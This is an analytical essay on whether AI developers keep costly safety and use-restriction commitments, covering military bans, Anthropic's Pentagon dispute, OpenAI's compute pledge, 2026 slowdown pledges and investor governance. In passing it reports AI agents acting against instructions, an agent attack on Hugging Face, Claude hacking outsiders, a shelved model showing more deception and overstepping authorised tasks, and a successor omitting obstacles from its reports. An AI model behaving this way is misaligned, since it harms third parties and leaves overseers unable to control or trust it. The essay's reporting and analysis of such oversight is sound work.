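In February 2025 Google deleted its list of AI applications it would not pursue, which had included weapons. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments with shared values should work together to support national security. By July the Pentagon had awarded Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each.

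Hassabis and Manyika may well have believed their argument, which many people found more persuasive after Russia invaded Ukraine. But Google's employees had also lost some of the power that had won them the ban, and a promise made to satisfy employees may not last once the company stops being afraid of losing them. In 2024 Google fired dozens of employees over protests against a cloud contract with Israel.

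OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses until 10 January 2024, when the company removed the phrase in a new version it described as clearer. Sam Biddle reported the removal in *The Intercept* two days later. OpenAI still prohibited customers from using its service to develop weapons or harm people. It said the blanket ban had seemed to rule out work it approved of, such as cybersecurity tools for DARPA, a Pentagon research agency.

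This was a reasonable objection to the old wording, but OpenAI's military work soon went beyond cybersecurity. In December 2024 it agreed to work with Anduril, a defence company, on systems that protect soldiers from drones. Google and OpenAI both removed their bans before signing their largest military contracts, so neither clearly broke a commitment, but employees who had joined because of the bans still lost them.

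### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic supplied its Claude models for use on the Pentagon's classified networks, and it had never promised to stay out of military work. But it ruled out using the models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement. Early in 2026 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, demanded that Anthropic allow any lawful use.

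The Pentagon threatened to cancel Anthropic's contract, label the company a supply-chain risk and force it to comply under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence. On 26 February Amodei publicly refused. The next day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would apply the supply-chain risk label. Anthropic was the first American company to receive it, according to *An interview with Dario Amodei* (2026).

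The label threatened much more than the $200 million contract, because other military suppliers might also have to stop using Claude. Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, told a court that the government's actions could cut the company's 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. In the interview, Amodei apologised for how he had handled the crisis but said he would still challenge the label in court.

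Anthropic brought two lawsuits in March, and the early rulings, neither of them final, were mixed. On 26 March Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked Trump's order and Hegseth's label. She found that the government had probably retaliated illegally against Anthropic for criticising it in public. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend another designation, made under a different law, while it considered the case. Anthropic could therefore work with civilian agencies again but remained shut out of Pentagon contracts.

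Anthropic had some commercial reasons to refuse. Amodei argued that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, so a cautious supplier might have refused even without an ethical rule. The refusal was also good publicity. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store, and hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed a letter of support.

But when Anthropic refused, it faced explicit threats from the government and could not be sure of those benefits. It also kept both restrictions after the government had acted on its threats, so it was not just bluffing. This is probably the clearest case of an AI company risking a large loss to keep a use restriction. The restrictions may have been easier to keep because they were narrow. They left Anthropic free to sell to the military for most purposes, whereas Google's ban had ruled out a whole line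 of business.

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement within hours of Trump's order. Altman said the agreement included the same two limits, but the terms OpenAI released allowed all lawful uses and required human control of weapons only where the law or department policy required it. Critics said the government could loosen the weapons limit by changing its policy. OpenAI replied that the contract referred to the rules in force when it was signed. A few days later, OpenAI added stronger wording on surveillance.

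### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out how people could control AI much more intelligent than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date", to be used over four years. Few safety commitments have included a number like this, and the promise helped the team recruit.

The promise became difficult to keep almost immediately, because any chip the safety team used was unavailable to customers and other researchers. ChatGPT was so popular that in November 2023 OpenAI briefly stopped accepting new paying subscribers. In May 2024 Jeremy Kahn reported in *Fortune*, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that the team had never received anything close to 20% and that the company had repeatedly turned down its requests for more. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, resigned that month and wrote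 that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI then dissolved the team, less than a year after creating it.

The commitment's wording makes it hard to say how badly OpenAI did. If OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023, the team would be due 20 units over four years, or five a year if spread evenly. If the whole company used 200 units in 2025, the team's share that year would be only 2.5%. Many readers probably thought the team would get a fifth of all OpenAI's computing power, which would have been 40 units that year. OpenAI could also have saved most of the 20 units for the end of the four-year period, in July 2027.

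A shortage of chips may not be the whole explanation. Ilya Sutskever, the team's other leader, had voted to remove Altman as chief executive in November 2023. Altman returned within days, and the team lost much of its influence inside the company. OpenAI might have treated the team better if its leaders had been on good terms with Altman, but a commitment that depends on one person's standing with the chief executive offers little protection. Outsiders could not see that anything was wrong until people left. If OpenAI had published the team's share of computing power quarterly, outsiders would have known by the end of 2023.

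### The September statements

In late summer 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI paused some of their training after AI agents took real-world actions against instructions. Fortune (2026) reported that some people in the industry credited an open letter for the pauses. Roon, a popular AI commentator, hoped that next time the companies would act before anything went wrong.

On 12 September the leaders of the four largest American AI developers endorsed slowing AI development within nine hours of each other (timeline in Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). At 10 a.m. Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which argues that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that safety work can keep up. An hour later Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now called SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right." Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m., and at 7 p.m. Hassabis called the essay's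 direction correct.

The statements were vague about what anyone would do. Amodei's plan had three steps: evaluators inside each company with employee-level access, joint control of the pace by companies and democratic governments, and coordination with China. A company could take only the first step alone. Anthropic committed to it at once, and Altman said OpenAI would follow, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Altman also said that OpenAI did not need to wait for a new law or an antitrust exemption before working on safety.

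Amodei's plan also contained a competitor clause that applied to whole countries. He wrote that democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian states, chiefly China. In November he estimated that the American lead was rarely more than six to 12 months, so by his estimate the total slowdown could not last much longer than that.

David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, their statements were either an election-season stunt or a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that would protect them from competitors. This was a fair test, and by early December the two had done more to meet it than the other companies.

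| Company | Statement on 12 September | What followed by early December |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Companies must slow the improvement of their models | Embedded evaluators, a delay of at least six weeks to its next model, data on training progress |
| OpenAI | Agreed on the need "to pace the frontier" | Embedded evaluators, a shelved model, a new safety framework, data on training progress |
| Google DeepMind | Right direction, but the details need work | No comparable measure widely reported |
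| SpaceXAI | "Dario is right" | No comparable measure widely reported |

Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI may have slowed down without announcing it. But neither Hassabis nor Musk had promised anything specific, so it is hard to imagine how either company could have broken a commitment.

The four companies had still not agreed on a common limit on how fast they would develop AI. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* reports that Altman described to OpenAI's staff three proposals the industry had discussed, and it stresses how difficult it would be to get every developer to agree.

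One difficulty is measuring how fast each company is advancing. In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested using pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how wrong its predictions are. Developers would agree on a minimum loss and promise not to go below it until they could understand and monitor AI well enough, for example because someone had invented a better way to check models' reasoning.

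OpenAI also published figures on its pretraining loss. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) calculates that the company's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then, roughly seven times as fast. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Pachocki's admission that OpenAI's figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". On 4 December Anthropic published its own loss curve in response, a small example of the race to the top that Amodei describes, although here Anthropic was following OpenAI.

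A limit based on loss, a measure of a model's prediction error, would be difficult to apply fairly. Models read text in pieces called tokens, and companies divide text differently. Suppose two models predict a sentence equally well, with a total error of 12. If one splits the sentence into 12 tokens and the other into 16, their losses per token are 1 and 0.75, and the second model looks better than it is. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple limit per token would stop Anthropic earlier. The companies could probably fix this by measuring the error per character.

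Loss covers only the first stage of training, and this problem would be harder to fix. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A company could therefore stop at the agreed limit on loss and keep making its model more capable through reinforcement learning. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, still considers the proposal a valuable contribution.

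### The model OpenAI shelved

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but Reuters reported on 28 September that the company had dropped the plan ("OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports"). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the problems included more deception and trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

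In its framework, OpenAI promised to hold back models whose severe risks it had not sufficiently reduced, but it is unclear whether that or any other published promise required it to hold back this model. If OpenAI had released the model, few outsiders could have shown that it had broken a rule.

OpenAI gave up a finished or nearly finished product, but not for long, since it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. "Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol" (November 2026) reports that the new model scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. In two tests, it more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work. OpenAI may have been applying a rule that a new model should not be clearly worse than the one it replaces.

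OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold GPT-6.1 Astra back, because businesses do not want to buy an agent that deceives them or does things they have not authorised. The company was under investigation over the attack on Hugging Face, and Altman had endorsed a slower pace only 16 days earlier. A company with no safety framework might have made the same choice. The episode is still mildly encouraging, because OpenAI ran tests that could stop a release and acted on the results.

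### Anthropic's six-week delay

News reports disagreed about what Anthropic had paused on 30 November. Eadicicco reported for CNN that it had paused the general release of new advanced models. In the passage of his essay reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei wrote only that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model "from November to January". The delay will presumably push back that model's release, but the passage does not rule out releasing other models in the meantime.

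Anthropic said it would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety by January. Nolan reported that it had also indefinitely moved dozens of technical staff from building models to alignment, security and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. These transfers may be the larger sacrifice, since they could slow Anthropic's work on new models long after the six weeks are over.

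No published commitment clearly required the delay, since meeting the threshold for automated research did not by itself oblige Anthropic to stop. Anthropic seems more likely to have been acting on Amodei's September essay.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and six weeks would be half of a three-month lead. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) also reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. At that rate, six weeks of work would equal about 12 weeks at the old pace.

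Sceptics have suggested several other explanations for the delay. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining a group of models and needed its chips for the next stage of training anyway, in which case the delay would be a very small sacrifice. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a trick. That is plausible, but OpenAI employees kept quiet about the company's broken promise on computing power for most of a year.

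Anthropic was also under pressure from its critics. A few days before its shares began trading on 19 November, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab, and on the day trading began more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters. Amodei's essay also asked Congress for new laws, and lawmakers may be more willing to listen to a company that has already made a sacrifice. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement, so investors evidently did not see the delay as a serious loss.

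Rumours had also spread that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption. According to Semblen's *Anthropic delays training of next AI model*, the company said on 1 December that it had found a way to undo one type of encryption, with no practical consequences for today's security systems. Amodei denied that a safety or security incident had caused the delay. A worrying research result is not such an incident, so it could still have been the cause, but there is no evidence that it was.

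*Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), a sceptical account published the day before the announcement, argued that Anthropic was racing to build the most capable AI it thought it could control, and would then pause and use up its lead on alignment research before racing on. On this view, a late pause is part of Anthropic's racing strategy. But CA23 also expected Anthropic's lead to be less than a month when it paused. If its lead was that short in November, a six-week delay risked letting a rival overtake it, which was a bigger sacrifice than most sceptics allow.

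Outsiders should be able to learn more in 2027. The evaluators working inside Anthropic could report what the company did with its chips during the delay and whether its security had improved before pretraining began. If Anthropic still fell short of its new standard in January and extended the delay while a rival released a better model, that would be much stronger evidence than the announcement.

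### Nine lapses and nine sacrifices

Supporters and critics of an AI company can each choose episodes that support their view. On 19 October 2026, Nathan Calvin of Encode criticised Anthropic's response to the backlash over its leaked draft AI bill. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei replied on X two days later with nine decisions that he said had cost Anthropic money and made AI safer.

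*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces Amodei's reply and lists Calvin's nine complaints. Four of these concerned Anthropic's efforts to advance AI quickly: a team designing its own chips, deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy internal spending on automating AI research, and Claude's leading role in 26% of AI development tasks. Two others concerned its rules: the rewritten Responsible Scaling Policy and the separate compliance document.

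The other three were about how Anthropic dealt with governments and the public. It had told Congress that incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, a claim it later withdrew. It had said that "you can't do safety from second place". And its draft bill would have overridden significant parts of state AI law.

Amodei's list included the fight with the Pentagon, support for SB 53 and for limits on chip exports to China, strict filters against biological weapons, and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. He also cited Anthropic's long risk reports, an essay on AI policy, and a gift of 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. His most striking example was the delayed release of the Mythos models. Anthropic had them in February but gave them only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence until June, when it had stronger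 safeguards. Amodei thought the delay had probably used up much of a several-month lead.

He dismissed Calvin's first four points as ordinary business and defended the new rules as necessary for flexibility. He conceded that Anthropic could have handled the last three better. Mowshowitz agrees that the nine decisions came at substantial cost, but thinks that in several cases other considerations forced the decision, sometimes in ways the public could not see.

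Few of the 18 items show whether Anthropic keeps its promises. No commitment barred it from building chips or required it to support a law. Supporting limits on chip exports may not have been a sacrifice, because the limits hurt Anthropic's Chinese competitors. The biological filters and the Pentagon dispute are better tests, because Anthropic had set rules in advance and following them was expensive. The best example on Calvin's side is the rewritten policy, in which Anthropic withdrew a promise that might soon have become costly.

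Even if all 18 examples were perfect, they would be little evidence of how often Anthropic keeps its word. Suppose it faced 100 decisions in a year in which keeping a commitment required a sacrifice. Amodei could list nine commitments it kept, and Calvin nine it broke, as long as Anthropic kept between 9 and 91 of the 100.

Famous episodes aren't representative either. People know about Google's weapons ban because employees protested, and about OpenAI's pledge of 20% of its computing power because researchers resigned. Outsiders rarely hear about it when a manager drops a planned test or a colleague insists on running it.

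### What a fair sample would need

Researchers could first copy every commitment a group of companies had published by a certain date, before anyone knew which would become hard to keep. For each one, they would write down what event would trigger it and what would count as keeping it. They would then look for every such event over the next two years, including those that attracted no attention, and record whether the company kept, broke or revised the commitment.

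Researchers measuring how often companies keep costly commitments would have to decide in advance how to count those that were revised or withdrawn. Suppose 20 commitments were about to become costly, and the companies kept seven, broke three and withdrew ten beforehand. The companies would have kept 70% of the commitments still in force, but 35% of the original 20. The higher figure is fair to a company that openly corrected a bad rule, while the lower one is more useful to an employee who wants to know whether a promise will still be in force when it becomes costly.

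Researchers would also need many cases. If companies kept 14 of 20 costly commitments, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 48% to 85%. A simple count would also give a late report and a stolen model equal weight, so researchers should publish results for minor and major commitments separately.

The hardest part would be finding the cases that drew no public attention. Embedded evaluators could help by logging each decision in which someone cited a commitment, along with what the company would have given up by following it and what the company did. They could publish the totals without revealing secrets. The log would miss cases in which nobody remembered the commitment, so the evaluators would also need to check a random sample of decisions against the company's published rules.

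## Evidence on investors: funding data, experiments and changes of ownership

Investors may have more power than anyone else to make a company keep or drop a promise, but outsiders rarely see their negotiations. An investor could refuse to fund a startup that turns customers away on principle, or make that principle a condition of funding. The best evidence on how investors behave comes from funding records and experiments. Most of it concerns social and environmental aims in general, so it applies only loosely to promises about biased software or dangerous models.

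### What the law asks of a public benefit corporation

Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations (PBCs) in Delaware, where most venture-backed American startups incorporate. According to *Breaking with Shareholder Primacy* (Chen and Mezzanotti, 2026), a PBC's directors must balance profit, the public benefit named in its charter and the interests of people the company materially affects. The company must also report to its shareholders at least once every two years.

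The law does not specify how directors should strike the balance. A PBC that sells hiring software and names fair hiring as its benefit could spend 1% of its budget on bias testing or 20%, and its directors could probably defend either. The company does not have to publish its report or let an outsider check it, although its charter can require more. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, so a job applicant whom the software treated unfairly could not sue on this ground. Shareholders who sue must own at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less.

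A company's charter is harder to change than a web page because shareholders must approve the change, but those shareholders might profit if the company dropped its mission.

The PBC form mostly gives directors permission to put something ahead of profit. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, reports an example from Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley. Elon Musk's 2022 offer for Twitter was so far above what advisers thought the company was worth that, according to Gadinis, the directors would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing it, even if they thought Musk was the wrong owner. The directors of a PBC could have considered more than the price.

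### Do missions put investors off?

Economists have traditionally expected PBCs to struggle to raise money, because their directors may spend it on things that do not benefit shareholders. Chen and Mezzanotti tested this with records of every PBC registered in Delaware by the end of 2024. They found 5,588 PBC corporations, about 1% of all corporations formed there since the state introduced the form in 2013.

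Of the PBC startups formed between 2013 and 2021, 11.2% raised venture capital within three years, compared with 5.6% of other startups. The gap narrowed to 2.9 percentage points when Chen and Mezzanotti excluded companies that had converted to PBCs and compared startups formed in the same year. It stayed about the same when they also compared startups in the same industry and state, although they had to use a language model to predict both from the company's name and year of incorporation. In a test on startups with known details, the predictions were correct 72% of the time for industry and 79% for state.

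Among companies that converted to PBCs and raised venture capital, nearly 80% converted after their first investment, many at about the same time as they received it. Venture capitalists can usually veto a change of legal form, so they must at least have tolerated these conversions. They may have shared the mission, or the founder of a promising startup may have wanted the change and they did not think it worth opposing.

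Chen and Mezzanotti think some investors actively want social missions. Public pension funds supply more than 30% of venture funds' money. After some American states restricted their pension funds from considering anything but financial returns, venture investment in local PBCs fell significantly and founders created fewer of them. This is better evidence than the simple funding gap because the founders did not choose the policy, but states that adopt such policies may differ from others in ways that also affect PBCs. Funds with stated social aims were also much more likely to invest in PBCs.

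If this explanation is right, support for missions depends on what is popular with pension funds and other institutions. PBCs' share of new Delaware corporations peaked at about 1.3% in 2020 and then declined. Chen and Mezzanotti link the decline to fading enthusiasm for ethical investing.

These figures record a company's legal form and funding, but not whether it kept its mission or even which public benefit it promised. An investor who thinks the duty to pursue that benefit is unenforceable has little reason to object to it. Chen and Mezzanotti also found that PBCs did at least as well as other companies when their investors came to sell. That could mean that a mission is good for business, but it could also mean that most PBCs operate like any other company.

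### Experiments with investors and founders

Funding records cannot show how an investor would have treated the same startup without its mission. To test this, Ye Zhang, an economist at the Stockholm School of Economics, asked about 70 American venture capitalists to rate more than 1,200 invented startup profiles, some of which, chosen at random, included a social or environmental aim (*Impact Investing and the Venture Capital Industry*, 2023). The investors knew the profiles were fictional, but they had a reason to answer honestly because Zhang used their ratings to match them with real startups.

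Investors who cared only about profit rated their interest in contacting startups with a mission 3.63 percentage points lower, on average, than their interest in those without one. The difference appeared mainly for startups that were otherwise attractive. When one of these had a mission, the investors also expected lower profits and spent eight to ten seconds longer on its profile, which Zhang takes as a sign that companies with a mission are harder to evaluate. Investors who described themselves as interested in social impact also expected lower profits from startups with a mission, but were just as willing to contact them.

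The penalty is small, and investors may be wrong to apply it. In the year after the experiment, real startups with a mission were about four percentage points more likely than others to raise new venture capital and about two points less likely to close. Zhang warns that these are only correlations.

Because PBCs are so rare, they can raise money more often than other startups even if most investors would rather avoid them. Suppose 1,000 startups include ten PBCs, and 60 investors each back a different company. If 58 refuse to consider PBCs and the other two want one, 20% of the PBCs get money, compared with 6% of the rest. Dedicated impact investors can't fully explain the funding gap in Delaware this way, because the gap stayed about the same when Chen and Mezzanotti excluded deals that involved them. For the explanation to hold, some people at more conventional funds would also have to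 like companies with missions.

Founders also choose their investors. *Startups' Strategies for Green Funding Adoption* (Zhang, 2024) reports an experiment in which 409 American founders each rated 20 invented venture capitalists in return for a list of ten real ones who suited them. Founders were 3.47 percentage points less interested in investors with environmental goals than in similar investors without them. They thought investors with these goals were less likely to make their startup profitable and less likely to invest in it. A repeat of the experiment with 65 founders in 2023 gave similar results.

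Zhang then tested whether founders disliked these investors or only feared lower profits. The founders entered a lottery in which the winners could take $500, or give up part of it for a longer list of 200 investors. Some founders learned that the longer list would favour investors with environmental, social or governance goals who were as suitable as the others. These founders were about 13% more likely to buy the list, and Zhang estimates that founders would pay at least $77 extra for it. So founders liked ethical investors when they expected no financial loss.

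Founders of small startups were among the most reluctant to work with environmental investors, and founders in general avoided ethical investors more when funding was scarce, as in a recession. So when startups are most tempted to break a promise, they may also be least likely to choose an investor who would hold them to it.

A pledge to test for bias differs from an environmental mission, and investors might see it as either a sensible way to avoid lawsuits or a threat to the release schedule. The closest evidence on AI startups is Impink's survey, which linked later funding to ethical actions that involved a sacrifice, but not to having principles. An experiment like Zhang's could test the effect of a pledge directly by showing investors the same hiring-software startup with and without a promise to delay any release that fails an audit.

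### A pledge by the investors themselves

In October 2023, several venture capital firms promised to encourage responsible AI at the startups they fund. The organiser was Responsible Innovation Labs, a group founded by Hemant Taneja of the venture firm General Catalyst and two former executives of the payments company Stripe. The US Commerce Department gave feedback on the plan. *Commerce Department and VC firms partner to encourage "responsible" AI use* (Confino, 2023) lists Mayfield, Bain Capital Ventures, Institutional Venture Partners and Lux Capital among the other signatories. The safeguards included disclosing safety evaluations, submitting to regular audits and making the improvements recommended in the audits.

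The investors signed the pledge, but the startups would have to carry out most of it. A venture firm could require the audits in its investment contracts. If it only recommended them, a startup with a deadline could ignore the advice without penalty. It is unclear how many startups have undergone such audits, or whether any signatory has refused to fund a startup for declining one. The firms could settle this by publishing the number of audits each year.

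The organisers argued that startups would benefit because investors and customers would not want to give money to a company that could not guarantee responsible use. If that were generally true, startups would hardly need a pledge to persuade them to act responsibly. Zhang's results suggest that profit-driven investors slightly disfavour startups with ethical aims, at least when those aims are social or environmental.

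### How investors gain control

Investors seldom need to ask a company to break a promise, because funding deals give them other ways to influence it. If a founder owns a whole company, and in each of four funding rounds it issues investors new shares that make up 20% of the enlarged company, the founder ends up with 41% and can be outvoted if all the other shareholders agree. Investors often also demand a board seat and a veto over decisions such as selling the company or issuing new shares. They can also pay in instalments and make later ones depend on the company meeting conditions.

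Most venture funds must also return money to their own investors within about ten years, so they eventually need each startup to be sold or go public. A founder may have to consider how a buyer would view the company's promises long before one appears. A ban on military customers, for example, could lower the price a defence contractor would pay.

A company can give outside investors few formal rights and still depend on them for money. The largest AI developers have tried several ways to limit investors' control, with mixed results.

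### OpenAI's board crisis and restructuring

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it created a company to raise money, but left the nonprofit's board in charge and capped investors' profits. The cap for the earliest investors was 100 times their investment. Any profits above investors' caps would go to the nonprofit.

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Investors had no seats on the board and could not overrule it. But Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to the company, offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who followed him, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Many of them were also about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at around $86 billion, and the crisis put that deal at risk. Altman returned within five days, and three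 of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

The nonprofit had full legal control, but using it could have left the company without staff. This tested the board's power more than it tested any safety commitment. A law firm that OpenAI hired to review the events concluded that concerns about product safety had not prompted the dismissal.

Investors then began to attach conditions to their funding. In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion, and news reports said that investors could ask for their money back if the company did not restructure within two years. In 2025 the Japanese investor SoftBank led a round of up to $40 billion, which could shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year.

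OpenAI first proposed turning its business into a PBC that the nonprofit would no longer control. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, it said the nonprofit would keep control. It completed the conversion that October. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company and the right to appoint its directors. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors owned the rest.

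The investors got ordinary shares and an end to the caps on their profits. The attorneys general obtained the main protections for the mission, including a rule that directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding on safety and security. This is stricter than ordinary PBC law, which would let directors weigh the two. The rule may be hard to apply because a decision about when to release a model concerns both safety and revenue.

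The reported conditions were about OpenAI's structure and investors' profits, not its safety policies. There is no public evidence that an investor asked OpenAI to weaken a particular safety commitment. But the new structure removed the caps on investors' profits, which gives them more reason than before to oppose a long pause.

### xAI's quiet change

xAI registered as a benefit corporation in Nevada in 2023. CNBC reported in August 2025, from state records, that the company had dropped this status by 9 May 2024. Later that month xAI announced a $6 billion funding round, but it is not clear whether investors had asked for the change.

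xAI did not announce it, and even a competitor seems to have missed it. Chen and Mezzanotti quote Altman's explanation of why OpenAI would become a PBC, in which he described the form as standard for "other AGI labs like Anthropic and X.ai". He wrote this in May 2025, a year after xAI had given it up. Customers and employees who valued xAI's legal duty to the public could have relied on it for more than a year after it had ended.

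### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic gives some control to people who do not profit from the company. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust has five trustees and owns a single special share. The share lets the trustees elect directors, but it pays them nothing and they cannot sell it. The trustees' backgrounds include AI safety, national security and public policy.

Before Anthropic sold shares to the public, its board had seven seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on LessWrong, explains that the trust could fill four of them, holders of common shares two, and investors with preferred shares one. But one of the trust's seats was vacant in October 2026, so if its three directors had disagreed with the other three, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could have broken the tie.

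The share offering changed who chooses the directors:

| Who chooses | Seats before the offering | Seats after it |
|---|---|---|
| The trust alone | 4, one of them vacant | 3 |
| The trust, with the consent of the board's nominating committee | 0 | 1 |
| Holders of common shares | 2 | 3, with the founders holding 50.1% of the votes |
| Investors with preferred shares | 1 | 0 |

Ortutay reports that the founders will probably control the nominating committee. Its members include Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, which carries a Reuters report. Stock exchange rules normally require such a committee to be independent, which would have limited the founders, but Anthropic is exempt because the trust formally controls most of the board.

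Formally, the trust still elects a majority of the directors. But if it disagreed with the founders, it could be sure of replacing only three of the seven. Gadinis also points out that the trust cannot make everyday decisions. If it disliked how the company was handling a dangerous model, it would have to go through the effort of removing directors.

Outside investors have even less power, since the founders can outvote them in electing the other three directors. Anthropic's commitments are therefore fairly well protected from shareholders who want faster growth, but much less protected from a change of mind by the founders. The founders are also large shareholders, although they have promised to give away 80% of their wealth.

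Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Outsiders cannot check all the details, because Anthropic has not published the trust agreement. The post on LessWrong assumes that the agreement lets some large majority of shareholders dissolve the trust. The size of that majority matters because, if it were 85%, the founders could block any attempt by outside investors. The trust would have little protection if the founders were part of the majority.

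Anthropic's trust will gain power once most of the founders have left and their special shares no longer exist, and Mowshowitz expects it to run the company from then on. Directors will then serve staggered three-year terms, which would slow a hostile takeover. Until then, the trust's most useful safety powers may be the smaller ones in Anthropic's policy, such as requesting an outside review of a risk report.

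### What Anthropic told its shareholders

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must file an S-1, which describes its business and its risks. Anthropic published its S-1 on 26 October 2026. The risk section is about 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 in the filing of Meta, then called Facebook, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). In that section, Anthropic warns that its own technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

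Such warnings make it harder for shareholders to claim later that a company misled them, so their length is weak evidence of how careful Anthropic will be. They could still help Anthropic keep a promise that reduces its profits, because investors who have read that the company may put its mission ahead of profit have less reason to complain when it does.

The filing's promises were more cautious than those in Amodei's September essay. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic committed to letting in outside evaluators but presented the rest of the slowdown as something the whole industry would have to do. It also told investors that its core plan was to use AI to improve AI, and that it would lose to its rivals if it failed. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety, which a company trying to sell shares has obvious reasons to do.

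In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might value Anthropic less because it was a public benefit corporation. Even if some did, many others wanted the shares. On 18 November Anthropic sold them at $83 each, above the expected range, valuing the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). It raised a record $81.3 billion, and the shares jumped when trading began, as CBS News reported in *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*.

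Investors may still have applied a discount because of the mission. If they would have paid $90 for an otherwise identical company without it, the mission reduced Anthropic's value by about 8%, and nobody could tell from the price. But any discount was too small to stop the largest share offering in history.

Anthropic's need for money may put more pressure on it to weaken its promises than its shareholders' votes do. Mowshowitz puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion and its cash before the offering at $131 billion. Even with the money from the offering, it has little more than a quarter of what it has agreed to spend. The bills are spread over several years, and its revenue, which was $16.8 billion in the third quarter, can pay some of them. But a long pause would slow that revenue while the bills kept coming, and Anthropic might then have to ask investors for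 more.

Being listed may also make a company's promises easier to check. Gadinis expects shareholders' questions to bring out much more information, and that this could be as powerful as anything in Anthropic's corporate structure. Investors will probably ask most about what affects profits, so they may learn more about the cost of a delay than about whether it made the models safer.

### OpenAI's postponed offering

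OpenAI confidentially filed a draft for its own initial public offering in June 2026, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*, so the public could not read what the company said in it about safety.

In September Altman ruled out taking OpenAI public in 2026, telling Fortune that it would be "an ill-advised moment" given everything happening with safety (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). He added that OpenAI had to be able to make decisions that were not obviously in its shareholders' interest. That is a fair reason to wait, since new shareholders might object to a pause or a shelved model.

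But OpenAI had been leaning towards a delay since June, before its agents' attack on Hugging Face became public. Its main concern then was the offering by Musk's company SpaceX, whose shares had jumped and then quickly fallen. Markets were also unsettled. A company with no concern for safety might have waited too, and OpenAI could still raise money privately.

### How markets and customers took the slowdown

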